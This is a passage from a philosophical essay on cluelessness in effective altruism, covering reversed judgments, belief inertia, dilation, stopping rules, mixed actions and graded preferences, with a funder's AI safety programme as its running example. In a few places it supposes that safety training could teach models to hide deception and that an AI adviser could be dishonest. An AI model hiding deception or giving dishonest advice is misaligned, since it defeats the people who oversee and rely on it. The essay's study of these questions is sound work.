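A common reply to unawareness is that unknown effects cancel out on average, because if nobody knows whether an overlooked consequence will be good or bad, the two should be treated as equally likely. That works for the old woman crossing the road. DiGiovanni denies that it works here, because discovering a new danger is evidence about what else people have missed, and there is no reason to expect the evidence for more pessimism to exactly balance the evidence for less. A reader, Robi Rahman, responded that this would be good news, because if discoveries show which way estimates are biased, people can correct the estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries suggest corrections in several directions, and that nobody knows what the overall correction should be.

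Greaves and William MacAskill accept some imprecision but think it has limits. They doubt that any reasonable set of distributions includes one under which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. If they are right, the sign of such work as a whole is clearly positive, even though the size of its effect is very uncertain. DiGiovanni thinks they underrate the chance that the work backfires. They disagree about which distributions are reasonable, and neither side has a procedure for deciding that. One argument in the forum discussion of Mogensen's paper is that uncertainty depends on the facts of each case, so doubt about bed nets doesn't transfer to an AI research institute. DiGiovanni answers that the doubt has the same causes everywhere, namely overlooked possibilities and coarse categories. Even if that is true, those causes could create more doubt in some cases than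 in others.

Critics can also look for an easy comparison. Suppose someone with $1,000 can send it to a poor family abroad or spend it on a holiday. The family would almost certainly gain a lot, while the holiday would give modest pleasure to someone already comfortable. The transfer seems clearly to do more good.

The two choices have systematic distant effects. A richer family may eat more meat, which means more animals on farms. Its spending may add slightly to economic growth, which could bring new technologies sooner, including dangerous ones. The holiday also adds to growth, in other places, and to aircraft emissions. These effects make the comparison a case of complex cluelessness by Greaves's conditions. If the distant effects were symmetrical, this would be simple cluelessness and the family's gain would decide. In August 2026 DiGiovanni wrote that people are probably clueless at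 present about how any two actions compare.

If the family's extra gain is 1 unit and the net indirect effect could lie anywhere between −w and +w, the transfer is determinately better when w is less than 1. But w could be much larger than 1 if the indirect effects include a minute change in the fate of billions of future people. Defenders of the transfer can reply that the indirect effects of $1,000 are tiny, though the direct effect is small too. The example therefore shows that the argument has a very counterintuitive consequence, but it disproves the empirical premise only for someone who already has reason to think w is small.

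Other comparisons are determinate on anyone's view. If two people on a lifeless planet are certain to die within the hour, and one can relieve the other's pain, doing so does more good than not, because there are no later consequences to weigh. So we are not clueless about every conceivable choice, but it remains open how closely any real choice resembles this one. A safety programme resembles it very little if its supporters value it for its very long-run effects, but much more if they want it to stop particular failures in products that people use now.

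### The record of reversed judgments

DiGiovanni supports the empirical premise by citing past judgments that people later reversed. In one example, from Greaves and MacAskill, someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have supported the violent spread of Christianity and never thought of promoting science. The table gives four more recent examples and the doubts about each.

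| Intervention | Why it seemed good | What seemed to reverse the sign | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning people early about the dangers of advanced AI | It would encourage caution | It may have helped inspire the founding of AI laboratories | How much sooner powerful AI arrives as a result, and what the warnings achieved |
| Telling people that farmed animals are intelligent | They would eat fewer of them | They may eat a larger number of smaller animals instead | How often people make this substitution |
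| Preventing human extinction | Future people could live good lives | For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, survival may mean more of it | An argument about cooperation with distant civilisations points the other way again |
| Speeding up technological progress | It has made people richer and healthier | It may leave less time to make AI safe | Some researchers argue that faster progress could lower the total risk |

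A sceptic can fairly ask for one clear case in which informed people judged that an intervention improved the very long-run future and later evidence showed that it made that future worse. None of these examples is such a case. The warnings about AI come closest, but people who have thought hard about them still disagree about whether they did more good than harm. The medieval example shows a mistake about which considerations mattered most, and nobody has measured its effect on the present. The clearest reversal in any field may be the heart drugs that turned out to raise the death rate, but doctors could count those deaths within months.

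The lack of a clear case is weak evidence for either side. Nobody can observe the long-run sign of anything, so a confirmed reversal would be hard to find even if reversals were common. The argument needs a record of the apparent sign changing as people thought of new considerations, and the examples do provide that. But a list of reversals leaves out the new considerations that changed nothing, so it is little help in estimating how often the next consideration will reverse a judgment.

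A simple model shows how much depends on that frequency. Suppose n crucial considerations remain undiscovered, and that each independently reverses the apparent sign with probability f. The present judgment is right if the number of reversals is even, which has the probability

½[1 + (1 − 2f)ⁿ]

| Chance that each consideration reverses the sign | 5 considerations left | 20 considerations left |
|---|---|---|
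| 2% | 91% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 51% |
| 30% | 51% | just above 50% |

If f is below one half, the present judgment is better than a coin toss, though often by very little. With f at 10% and 20 considerations, it is about as good as Karnofsky's "50+ε%". If the possible benefit and harm are equal, someone with precise credences would still scale the programme on those odds.

The argument for an indeterminate sign needs the stronger claim that f itself could reasonably be above one half. That could happen if people choose interventions because they have already thought of the reasons in favour, so that the reasons they have missed are mostly against. With a single consideration left and f at 60%, the present judgment would be right only 40% of the time. The opposite bias is also possible, since cautious people may think of dangers first. Nobody has measured how often new considerations have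 reversed earlier judgments, so there is no reason to prefer the table's top row to its bottom one.

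## Whether research or waiting helps when the sign is indeterminate

When nobody knows how often new considerations reverse a judgment, people naturally look for more of them before acting, or wait until somebody else has found them. People who accept the argument for cluelessness doubt two assumptions behind these responses: that looking does more good than harm, and that it will eventually favour one side.

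### Fragile beliefs

Lewis treats complex cluelessness as a problem of fragile belief. A credence is resilient if further thought would barely change it, and fragile if further thought would probably change it a lot. A credence of one half that a fair coin will land heads is resilient. Someone who has never considered whether a larger population speeds up technological progress might also settle on one half, but an afternoon's reading would probably change her credence.

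On this view, delaying strangers by a few seconds is a simple case because nobody could ever learn which delays turn out well. Lewis's example of a complex case is economic growth in poorer countries. Bed nets may increase growth, and growth may matter far more to the distant future than the deaths the nets prevent. He thinks such growth is probably good in the long run, but he holds this belief weakly. He expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought would change his central estimate but reduce his uncertainty only a little.

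A rational person can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction, because she would then have a reason to move it at once. She can still expect it to move, and study is valuable if that could change her decision. Suppose the foundation's best estimate is that its programme does 10 points of good. A month's work on whether AI failures get worse gradually would change the estimate to either +40 or −20, with equal probability. Without that work, the foundation scales and expects 10 points. With it, the foundation scales if the estimate rises to +40 and abandons the programme otherwise, so it expects 20 points. The month is therefore worth 10 points before costs, even if the foundation remains very uncertain at the end of it. By contrast, a month spent refining the count of deceptions the training prevents might move the estimate to 7 or 13, which is worth nothing because the foundation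 would scale either way.

Lewis therefore thinks it is a grave mistake to guess at the decisive questions while working hard on easier, less important ones, and he suspects that effective altruists have made this mistake. He would rank questions by how much they affect the total and how much an hour's work would improve the guess. Breadth matters too. It is probably easier to work out whether growth is good in one country than whether it is good in general, but the general answer would help with many more decisions.

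The foundation may lack something other than information in the usual sense, a point Lewis credits to the researcher Phil Trammell. Professional poker players often decide whether it is worth paying to see another card, and they know how to interpret the card when they see it. A novice can have all the relevant facts and still not know how to put them together. A funder in the novice's position may gain more from a better way of weighing reasons than from another experiment.

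One forum commenter objected that this advice is useless to people who give to bed nets, because if growth turned out to matter most, they should look for a programme designed to promote growth, and it would be a suspicious coincidence if that were bed nets. The objection is sound, but it strengthens the case for studying the decisive question, because the answer could redirect a donor's whole budget.

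Another forum writer pointed out that uncertainty about some complex questions may also be resilient. He expected considerable uncertainty about panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature, to remain even after millions of years of work with advanced AI. Lewis allows for such cases. If research led only to an endless series of considerations, each reversing the last, he would be roughly indifferent to them, as he is to the effects of delaying strangers. But unknown effects cancel out in expectation only in simple cases, so Lewis has a good reason to stop studying a hopeless question but not to treat its effect as zero.

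### Ranges that evidence cannot narrow

Evidence may hardly help people with imprecise credences, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. Lewis illustrates it with a coin of unknown bias. Someone with no idea of the bias might start with a set of opinions that covers every possibility. A long run of tosses would change some of these opinions but barely affect others.

We can measure how strongly someone holds an opinion about a coin in imaginary tosses. Someone with an opinion of strength 10 in favour of tails reasons as if they had already seen 10 tails. The table shows the resulting credences that the next toss will be heads, after the coin has landed heads 70 times in 100 tosses.

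| Strength of the most stubborn opinions | Lowest credence in heads | Highest credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tosses | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 100 tosses | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 tosses | 0.06 | 0.97 |

Every row has the same evidence, but only the person who left out the stubborn opinions can conclude from it that the next toss is more likely to be heads.

Lewis imagines that one study, then several more, then a systematic review all find that bed nets increase population growth. Someone with imprecise credences holds a set of probabilities for this claim. Since reviews can be wrong, it would still seem permissible for the set to include one that stays below one half. That person may then never be able to say whether distributing the nets does more good than doing nothing, which Lewis counts against imprecise credences. Their defenders could exclude probabilities that respond too little to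 the evidence they expect to get, but he considers that ad hoc.

The problem is less severe when the range is moderate and people can study the question directly. The foundation's credence that its programme helps ran from 0.3 to 0.7. One study that was right 65% of the time could not settle the sign, but two independent studies of that quality could if they agreed, which would happen about 55% of the time. Two favourable results would raise the bottom of the range to about 0.60, and two unfavourable results would lower the top to about 0.40. With a range from 0.05 to 0.95, settling the sign would take five results in a row in the same direction, and the first five studies would all agree only about 12% of the time.

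These calculations require knowing how accurate each source of evidence is. The foundation can estimate how often an experiment on hidden deception gives the right answer, because researchers can plant deceptions and see whether the experiment finds them. Nobody can test an argument about whether a future controlled by AI would be worse than one controlled by people in this way, so the foundation can't tell how many such arguments would be enough.

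### Side effects of learning and saving

DiGiovanni accepts that research and saving could help people find better interventions later, and he includes both among what he calls low-footprint ways of building capacity. But he denies that anyone is in a position to say they do more good than harm overall. Someone who saves money for future opportunities may lead others to do the same, and a time-sensitive project that would have done a great deal of good may go unfunded. Someone who spends an evening thinking about which interventions are robust, instead of reading about virtue ethics, may find a certain strategy more salient and years later pursue it in place of something better.

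DiGiovanni admits that these worries look like nitpicking. He thinks this is because people give special weight to the consequences they intend and imagine that their future selves will simply carry out their present aims. Tremlett (2026), in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, invited forum users to question the argument. Michael St Jules asked whether DiGiovanni had ever done anything he could now justify preferring on impartial grounds, such as thinking a little more about how his work might backfire. DiGiovanni said he thought not.

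Kirdan (2026), in *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, asked why learning should be so unreliable in this domain when it works in others. It is easy to invent examples of learning that goes wrong in medicine or engineering too, and nobody concludes that doctors and engineers have no reason to learn. Our future selves differ from us, but perhaps not enough to invalidate the comparison. Someone who studies for an hour might miss an opportunity that resting would have brought, but that is true of any goal. Kirdan also found it strange that, if people could in principle stop being clueless about some class of actions, trying to do so should be no better justified than acting at random.

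DiGiovanni says elsewhere that he thinks impartial altruism differs from everyday matters in degree, not in kind. The foundation's figures show how much the degree matters. The table gives the expected value, in points, of scaling, abandoning, and running the 80%-accurate test and following its result, before subtracting the cost of the test.

| Credence that the programme helps | Scale now | Abandon now | Test, then follow the result |
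|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −40 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

Scaling and abandoning are incomparable, yet testing is at least 10 points better than either at every credence in the range. There can therefore be a determinate reason to study the sign even when it is indeterminate. The test uses up 5 of those points, so its side effects would have to do at least 5 points of harm to change this conclusion. For example, the attention the test attracts might make the foundation 5 percentage points more likely to fund some other programme that does 100 points of harm. That seems a large effect for one small experiment, and the foundation could also name side effects that favour testing.

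Whether research helps depends on how accurate the test is. With a test that is right 65% of the time, following the result would be worth −5 points at a credence of 0.3, which is worse than abandoning. DiGiovanni is concerned with the total effect on everyone who will ever live, and he doubts that any available study can predict that much better than chance. Kirdan's challenge succeeds where learning has a record of working. The foundation has such a record for experiments on how models behave but not for the distant future, so the analogy with other domains lends little support there.

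Kirdan also conceded that people with imprecise credences may have a reason to turn down free information. Good's theorem assumes precise credences. Without them, new information can widen a range of credences instead of narrowing it, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, hides it, and offers the foundation a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The foundation's credence in heads is 0.5, so the bet is worth $2.50. A bystander who knows both the coin and the programme's true sign then offers to say whether they match, meaning heads and the programme helps, or tails and it does harm. If they match, heads is exactly as likely as the programme's being good, so the credence in heads widens to between 0.3 and 0.7. If they don't match, it widens to the same range. The bet is then worth anything from −$2.50 to +$7.50, and a cautious foundation might refuse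 it. Knowing this beforehand, the foundation would rather not hear the bystander, and might even pay a little not to. It could avoid the problem by deciding in advance to take the bet whatever it hears, provided that it can keep to that plan.

### Safety research that nobody publishes

Two forum writers had earlier argued over whether private safety research could be harmful in expectation. One gave the example of a researcher who spends some time working out what would happen if a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake flipped a plus or minus sign inside an AI system. The researcher might do a poor job, or accidentally discover something dangerous and publish it, but the writer thought the expected value was clearly positive compared with nobody thinking about the problem.

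The other writer agreed that research kept private seems mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes, but denied that this made it good in expectation for someone with enough deep uncertainty. He had found it useful to learn about reversed signs and had changed his behaviour. But one of the main effects was to make him more clueless about nearly every intervention, and he had begun to look for combinations of projects whose risks offset one another.

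His experience shows that learning can leave someone less sure of what to do, but it doesn't show that he was worse off. If he had been confident only because he had overlooked a danger, losing that confidence was an improvement, though it had a downside if he had no better option.

The writers came close to agreement on publication. Results that help on some plausible views and are harmless on the rest can be published with little debate, while results that help on some views and do harm on others are disputed. The first writer put most technical safety research in the harmless group, and he thought the second writer put almost all of it in the disputed group. The first writer compared pursuing a project with a clear benefit and only vague dangers to a firefighter hosing a burning wall without stopping to wonder what else might happen if it gets wet. The second writer thought the dangers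 of real projects were usually as specific as the benefits, and he wanted them worked through case by case.

He also cited Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy. Each time Muehlhauser investigated an AI-related grant intended to benefit the long-run future, he found it nearly as likely to do harm as good, and he ended up mostly funding knowledge and talent instead. The first writer thought this applied mainly to policy work, Muehlhauser's specialty. Muehlhauser's experience is still discouraging, because studying many interventions before scaling them usually left him close to even odds.

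### Whether reversals become rarer

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests a way to tell whether further thought is likely to reverse a judgment. People often have the facts they need but haven't yet combined them. For example, someone may know that people who give up beef switch partly to smaller animals, and that small animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie of food, without noticing that a campaign against beef could therefore increase animal suffering. West treats this kind of unawareness as a shortage of computation, much like a chess player's.

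A beginner may capture a pawn with a bishop without noticing that the knight she is relying on is pinned, so that moving it would expose a more valuable piece. Chess programs can make the same kind of mistake, and they have to stop calculating at some point. Stockfish, the leading program, decides when to stop partly by how often its preferred move has changed. In West's example, the preferred move changes at the 16th round of search, so the program continues. It changes back at the 18th round and stays the same until the 20th, when the program plays it.

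To apply this to other choices, West lets v be the present estimate of how much better one action is than another, and R the average squared distance the estimate will still move if thinking continues indefinitely. He assumes that the thinker can't foresee the direction of the movement. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits the chance that complete reflection would reverse the sign:

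chance of reversal ≤ 1 / [1 + (|v| / √R)²]

If v is 20 points, the chance is at most 50% when √R is 20, 20% when √R is 10, and 6% when √R is 5.

A thinker can estimate R from how far past considerations moved their estimate. Suppose three considerations moved the foundation's estimate by 30, 15 and then 7.5 points, leaving it at +20. If the moves keep halving, √R is about 4.3 points and the chance of a reversal is below 5%. But if ten more considerations remain and each typically moves the estimate by 30 points, √R is about 95 points and the upper bound on the chance of a reversal is 96%, which is too high to be useful.

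West's most disputable assumption is that people think first of the considerations they themselves would judge biggest. He offers some informal evidence in *AMA*, a question session that DiGiovanni held on the forum in July 2026. When West joined the effective altruism movement, people talked a lot about finding crucial considerations. By 2026, they seemed to him to be discussing the same ideas as in 2016, only more precisely. In his view, the possible harm from early warnings about AI was a known risk whose size people had misjudged, not a recent discovery. Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to something in 2011, and in 2015 someone had told West that an organisation issuing such warnings did more harm than good for that reason.

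DiGiovanni replied that knowing about a risk only vaguely is itself a form of unawareness, and that people gave the risk too little weight because they had not pictured the specific way it would come about. Another participant thought ten years was too short to test claims about the far future, and preferred examples such as gunpowder, which Chinese alchemists discovered while seeking eternal life. West acknowledged that the movement might be bad at this kind of research, or that the big reversal might not have happened yet.

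Chess programs also have an advantage that altruists lack. Pedro Afonso, commenting on West's essay, noted that the programs judge positions well because their makers have trained them on many similar games, and that they can fail spectacularly on unfamiliar positions. West answered that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but he agreed that people should be sceptical of the estimate of R used in it. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, shortlisted West's essay in a competition with 76 entries and reported that the winning essays had not significantly changed the minds of the three judges, one of whom was DiGiovanni.

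### Keeping a record of reversals

A funder can turn West's idea into a check by having staff record, at regular points, each intervention's estimate and its sign, the hours worked so far, and what moved the estimate. Staff should do this as they go, because people who reconstruct their past opinions tend to remember having foreseen more than they did. Hours are a better measure than years, since an estimate that nobody is examining will not change. The table shows two invented programmes.

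| Hours of work | Reversals, first programme | Reversals, second programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 4 | 2 |
| 100 to 300 | 2 | 4 |
| 300 to 700 | 1 | 8 |

The first programme's estimated sign went from reversing 4 times per 100 hours to once per 400 hours. The second programme's reversed twice per 100 hours throughout, so its latest estimate deserves no more trust than its first. That steady rate over 700 hours is also some evidence that another 700 won't settle the sign.

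Staff should record how far the estimate moved as well as whether its sign changed. An estimate that moves between +1 and −1 changes sign often, but those changes matter little. A fall from +60 to +10 is alarming even though the sign stays the same. Staff should also separate changes caused by new facts from changes caused by rethinking old facts, because West's method covers only the latter.

Even a long run of considerations that leave the sign unchanged does not show that the sign is settled. After 30 in a row, the chance that each new one reverses it could still be as high as about 10%. At that rate, by the formula for repeated reversals, the present judgment would be right 66% of the time if five considerations remained and 51% if twenty remained. To bring the upper limit down to 2%, the foundation would need about 150 considerations without a reversal, and hardly any programme has had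 that many.

A funder also can't tell from the record how many considerations remain to be found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and counting the marked fish in a second, and a funder could use the same method. Suppose two teams separately list the considerations that bear on a programme, one finding 12 and the other 10. If 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 3 appear on both, the total is about 40, and they have found 19. But teams with the same training and friends will tend to think of the same things, so the estimate will usually be too low.

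A record of this kind can't reveal a blind spot that everyone involved shares. A falling rate of reversals may also mean people have stopped looking, perhaps because their jobs now depend on the answer. Even a perfectly stable estimate may be wrong. West says his method doesn't measure the quality of the information behind an estimate, and that a best guess about the long-run future could be quite bad.

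### Useful waiting and mere deferral

Waiting has value if a better method, new evidence or a wiser adviser is likely to arrive before the foundation has to choose, and would help it weigh the reasons on each side. Otherwise, the foundation will face the same reasons later, with less time to act on them. Lewis quotes a similar rule from Trammell, who advises people to ponder only if they expect to separate the better options from the worse ones soon enough to justify the delay. Someone who ponders without separating them will still be choosing at random, with less time left to act.

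The foundation's case shows how likely an answer must be for waiting to be the best choice. Its credence that the programme's sign is positive runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and waiting a year would remove a quarter of the programme's effect, whether good or bad. If the foundation would scale after a year without an answer, waiting is better than both scaling now and abandoning now, at every credence in the range, when the probability of learning the sign for certain within the year is above 57%. If waiting would remove half of the effect, even a guaranteed answer would not make it the best choice across the whole range. At a credence of 0.7, waiting would be worth 35 points and scaling at once 40.

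If h is 0, waiting narrows the expected value of scaling from a range of −40 to +40 points to a range of −30 to +30, but the sign is still indeterminate. With the earlier precise credence of 0.6, idle waiting lost 5 points. Here the foundation can't say whether waiting lost anything, because at a credence of 0.3 the delay prevented some harm.

How much the foundation should hope for from research or waiting depends on why the intervention's sign is indeterminate. In *AMA*, DiGiovanni leaned towards the view that people are clueless because they lack a good enough theory, so their cluelessness could in principle end. But he thought the bar was very high, because a theory would have to cover an enormously complicated web of factors, and better forecasting of events a few years away, even with AI's help, would not carry over to the far future precisely enough. He thought that sufficiently advanced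 AI might overcome these obstacles, but might not, since some of the relevant facts could be permanently out of reach. He guessed that people are getting slightly better at predicting long-run outcomes, mainly because watching AI develop helps them reason about the forces that will shape the far future.

Waiting for AI advisers is a poor plan for many safety interventions. An AI system capable enough to judge effects on whole civilisations is probably also capable enough to be dangerous, so its advice would become available at about the time the safety measures were needed. If the programme is meant to make that system honest, the foundation would also be asking for advice from a system that might be dishonest. Waiting makes more sense for choices that people can still make afterwards, such as how to distribute the wealth that AI produces.

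Saving the foundation's money in the meantime also carries risks. Aldred and Tremlett report that Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, favoured research and building up flexible resources because they do well on a graded measure of how justified a choice is. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* thought that accumulating resources indefinitely probably raises the chance that groups with military and political power will target their owner. DiGiovanni adds that passing resources to wiser successors doesn't help if the damage is irreversible by the time they know how to repair it, or if the resources end up with people who have other values. A foundation that holds $10 million for two years is unlikely to be targeted by such groups. It has more reason to worry that its specialists will take other jobs, or that its staff will come to prefer saving to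 deciding.

The programme raises several doubts, and the foundation can treat each one differently.

| Source of doubt | What could arrive before the choice | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training teach models to hide deception? | Experiments on matched models, in weeks | Study first |
| Do laboratories release models sooner because of it? | Their next release decisions, in months | Wait for one release if the method can stay private |
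| Do AI failures get worse gradually? | Some evidence from each new generation of models | Think for a fixed time and record each change of mind |
| Would a future under human control be better than one under AI? | Possibly a better theory, at no known date | Don't hold the programme back for an answer |

A grant officer who proposes to wait should therefore name what the foundation is waiting for, who is producing it, when it is due and which decision each possible result would favor. If she can't, she is probably just putting off the decision. The month of thinking about gradual failures also needs an end date, set before it begins. If the recorded sign is still reversing then as often as it did in the first week, another month is unlikely to help, and the foundation will have to choose without knowing the sign.

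## Choosing while the sign stays unresolved

Suppose the foundation has run every study it can afford and still has two probability distributions that seem equally reasonable. Scaling the programme has an expected value of +10 points under the optimistic distribution and −8 under the pessimistic one. Not scaling is worth 0 under both. Any weighted average of the two distributions also seems reasonable.

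The maximality rule permits the foundation to scale or not, because neither choice is better under both distributions. Mogensen concluded in 2019 that altruists with a long-term perspective lacked a compelling decision theory for such cases. West was shortlisted in an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument, which Tremlett and Aldred opened in June 2026 with *Announcing*. They offered $7,000 in ordinary prizes, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk.

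### A precise best guess

The simplest method is to weight the distributions and take the average. If the optimistic distribution has weight w, scaling is worth 10w − 8(1 − w) = 18w − 8 points, which is positive when w is above 4/9, or about 0.44. With equal weights, scaling is worth +1 point, so the foundation should scale.

This method always gives an answer, and the foundation can use the same weights for every decision. It also fits Elga's view in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that rational credences are precise. But even if Elga is right, his view does not determine which number to pick. A weight of 0.4 is as precise as 0.5, and it makes scaling worth −0.8 points.

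The main objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Even equal weights depend on how the foundation sorts the possibilities, as the credences about Lenman's book cover do. Suppose it divides the pessimistic distribution into two versions, one in which the training hides deception and one in which laboratories release models too early, each worth −8 points. Three equal weights then give (10 − 8 − 8)/3 = −2 points, and the foundation should not scale.

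A defender can answer that stating a weight at least lets colleagues dispute it, which is a good reason to write the number down but not evidence that the number is right.

### A coin flip and a pointless pilot

Suppose the foundation could also run a half-size pilot of the programme. Half the full programme's value is +5 or −4 points, but setting up the pilot subtracts 1 point, leaving +4 or −5. Suppose too that the pilot would teach the foundation nothing, because the effects that matter would appear too late.

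| Option | Optimistic distribution | Pessimistic distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +10 | −8 |
| Don't scale | 0 | 0 |
| Pilot that teaches nothing | +4 | −5 |
| Fair coin: scale on heads, don't on tails | +5 | −4 |

The maximality rule permits the pilot when the only alternatives are scaling and not scaling, because the pilot is better than not scaling under the optimistic distribution and better than scaling under the pessimistic one. But the coin flip is 1 point better than the pilot under both distributions, and any lottery that leads to scaling with a probability between 0.4 and 0.625 is also better than the pilot under both.

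The coin comes from Thornley's first-prize essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026). A mixed action is a commitment to let a lottery decide between other actions. Thornley calls an action nowhere-optimal if no distribution in the set makes it the best one. The pilot is nowhere-optimal because it beats not scaling only if w is above 5/9 and beats scaling only if w is below 1/3. A known theorem implies that, under standard conditions, for any nowhere-optimal action, some mixed action does better under every distribution in the set.

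In Thornley's own example, someone is so clueless about a claim that her credence in it could be below 1% or above 99%. She can save 100 lives if the claim is true, save 100 lives if it is false, or save one life for certain. Neither bet is better than the certain life at every credence she could have, but flipping a coin to choose between the bets saves 50 lives in expectation whatever her credence. Thornley concludes that she is justified in preferring the coin flip on impartial grounds. If he is right, DiGiovanni's conclusion that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other is false, even if his three premises are true.

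Thornley uses the coin flip to rule out the pilot, not as advice to the foundation. His rule forbids nowhere-optimal actions and permits any action that is the single best one under at least one distribution in the set. Scaling and not scaling both qualify, so the foundation may do either. When a reader asked how to choose in such a case, Thornley said he would first check for other moral considerations. He would then probably choose between the permissible options using his best guess, meaning the probabilities he would give if forced to name numbers.

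Another commenter pointed out that following the rule still differs from having precise credences, because someone can use one distribution today and another tomorrow. The foundation could scale the programme this year and pay for a campaign against it next year. Thornley accepted that he had perhaps overstated how close his rule comes to ordinary expected value.

The case against the pilot also assumes that it teaches the foundation nothing. Suppose the foundation would expand the programme after a good result and stop after a bad one, and that this adds 3 points under each distribution. The pilot is then worth +7 or −2, which beats the coin flip under both. It is also the best option when w is between about 0.22 and 0.67. If the result adds more than 1 point under each distribution, no lottery between scaling and not scaling beats the pilot. Before dismissing a pilot as a halfway measure,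 a funder should therefore ask whether any result would change a later decision.

Real nowhere-optimal actions are harder to find than this one. Thornley had proposed comparing an action with its close neighbours, arguing that reflection alone could hardly show that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation was better than giving $4.99 or $5.01. A commenter replied that the three amounts might be equally good, in which case $5 is not worse than either, and Thornley agreed that his test fails. He now asks whether ideal reflection could lead someone to judge an action at least as good as every alternative, which he considers a much harder test to run. It is easy to run in the foundation example, which has only four options, but a real funder can vary the size, timing and design of a programme in thousands of ways.

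Clifton also questioned whether anyone must prefer the coin flip to the pilot. If the coin lands heads, the foundation must choose between scaling and the pilot, and it has no preference between them. It has no preference after tails either. So if it preferred the flip beforehand, it would know that it would lose that preference once the coin landed, as with the two envelopes.

Thornley acknowledged an even stranger implication. Suppose one programme is worth +1,000 points under the optimistic distribution and −900 under the pessimistic one, and another has these values swapped. A lottery with a 1.5% chance of each programme, and a 97% chance of doing nothing, is worth 1.5 points under both distributions. The foundation should therefore prefer the lottery to a programme that certainly does 1 point of good, even though the lottery will almost certainly do nothing. Clifton suggested adding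 distributions to the set until present and future preferences agree. Thornley feared that this would require adding distributions that no amount of reflection could support, such as one in which how the coin lands is closely linked to an unrelated fact about the world.

In his comments as a judge, quoted by Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton called the argument neat but said being best under one distribution is very thin support. Staying at a relatively responsible AI laboratory might be the best choice under one distribution but terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. He was reluctant to let such weak support override other moral views.

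### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, also objects that the maximality rule ignores how lopsided a range is. If scaling were worth anywhere between −0.01 and +1,000,000 points, the rule would still permit abandoning the programme. Vinding thinks preferences should come in degrees, and he offers one simple formula for cases where neither option is better under every distribution:

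degree of preference for A over B = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The expected values of scaling range from −8 to +10, so the range has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 9. Both are 0 for not scaling. The degree of preference for scaling is therefore 1/9, or about 0.11, on a scale from −1 (full preference against scaling) to 1 (full preference for it). This equals the share of the range above zero, 10/18, minus the share below it, 8/18.

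Unlike the maximality rule, the formula responds to small improvements. If the programme were certain to do another half a point of good, the degree would rise from 1/9 to 1/6. The formula also separates weak cases from stronger ones. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone whose credence that an AI pause would lower existential risk ranges from 0.45 to 0.65. If 100 points are at stake either way, a pause is worth between −10 and +30 points, and the degree of preference for it is 0.5.

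Vinding advises wagering on the best-justified strategies in proportion to how well justified they are. The programme's degree of preference over doing nothing is 1/9, but the pilot that yields no information has a midpoint of −0.5 and a half-width of 4.5, so its degree of preference is −1/9. A small wager therefore makes sense only if the foundation can shrink the programme without paying much to set it up.

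The formula uses the midpoint for the same reason that someone might give the two distributions equal weight, and both choices can be called arbitrary. Vinding defends the midpoint because it minimises the largest possible error and favours neither end. He adds that some arbitrariness is better than using the maximality rule, whose result can change suddenly when a range shifts slightly. Still, if the pessimistic value were −11 instead of −8, the midpoint would be −0.5 and the foundation should lean slightly against scaling.

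DiGiovanni and Clifton both doubt that anyone knows the ends of such ranges well enough. DiGiovanni sees no reason to think the best case is larger or smaller than the worst case when he weighs the total consequences of two strategies. Vinding replies that a graded approach leaves far fewer cases undecided, and that comparing the strategies that seem best and worst should give a clear enough difference. But he allows that it may be impossible to say which option is better when the degree is close to 0. The foundation's 1/9 may be such a case.

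Clifton's other complaint was that the formula's ranking of two options can reverse when the same background effect is added to both. Vinding gave a numerical example in which two programmes have different expected values under four distributions. The background effect could come from a project that another funder will run whichever programme the foundation chooses.

| Option | Expected values under the four distributions | Midpoint |
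|---|---|---|
| A | +1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1, −1, +1, +1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background | −1, −1, +1, −1 | 0 |

The degree of preference for A over B is 0.5 without the background and −0.5 with it, even though the other funder's project adds the same amount to both options under each distribution. Vinding argued that this might be acceptable, because the background changes the range of expected values for the total outcome in different ways. Clifton considered this a serious defect in a measure of which option is better. He would instead use the midpoint of the differences between the options, which is 0 here with or without the background. That rule can produce circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

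Mogensen praised the essay's clarity and rigour but was unsure how to understand graded preferences, because whether one option should be weakly preferred to another seems to be a yes-or-no question.

### Setting aside the effects one cannot weigh

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop a different approach, in which people base a decision on the consequences they can compare and leave out, or "bracket", the rest. They illustrate it by putting numbers on Mogensen's choice between bed nets and a wish for a sick child. The nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise have malaria, and the wish is worth 1 unit to the sick child. Future generations lose 100 units if natural resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the wish is granted and anywhere from 30% to 80% if the nets are bought. The wish then has an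 expected value of 6 units and the nets anywhere from −60 to +15, so the maximality rule permits either. Bracketing leaves out the effects on future generations and compares only the 10 units from the nets with the 1 unit from the wish, which favours the nets.

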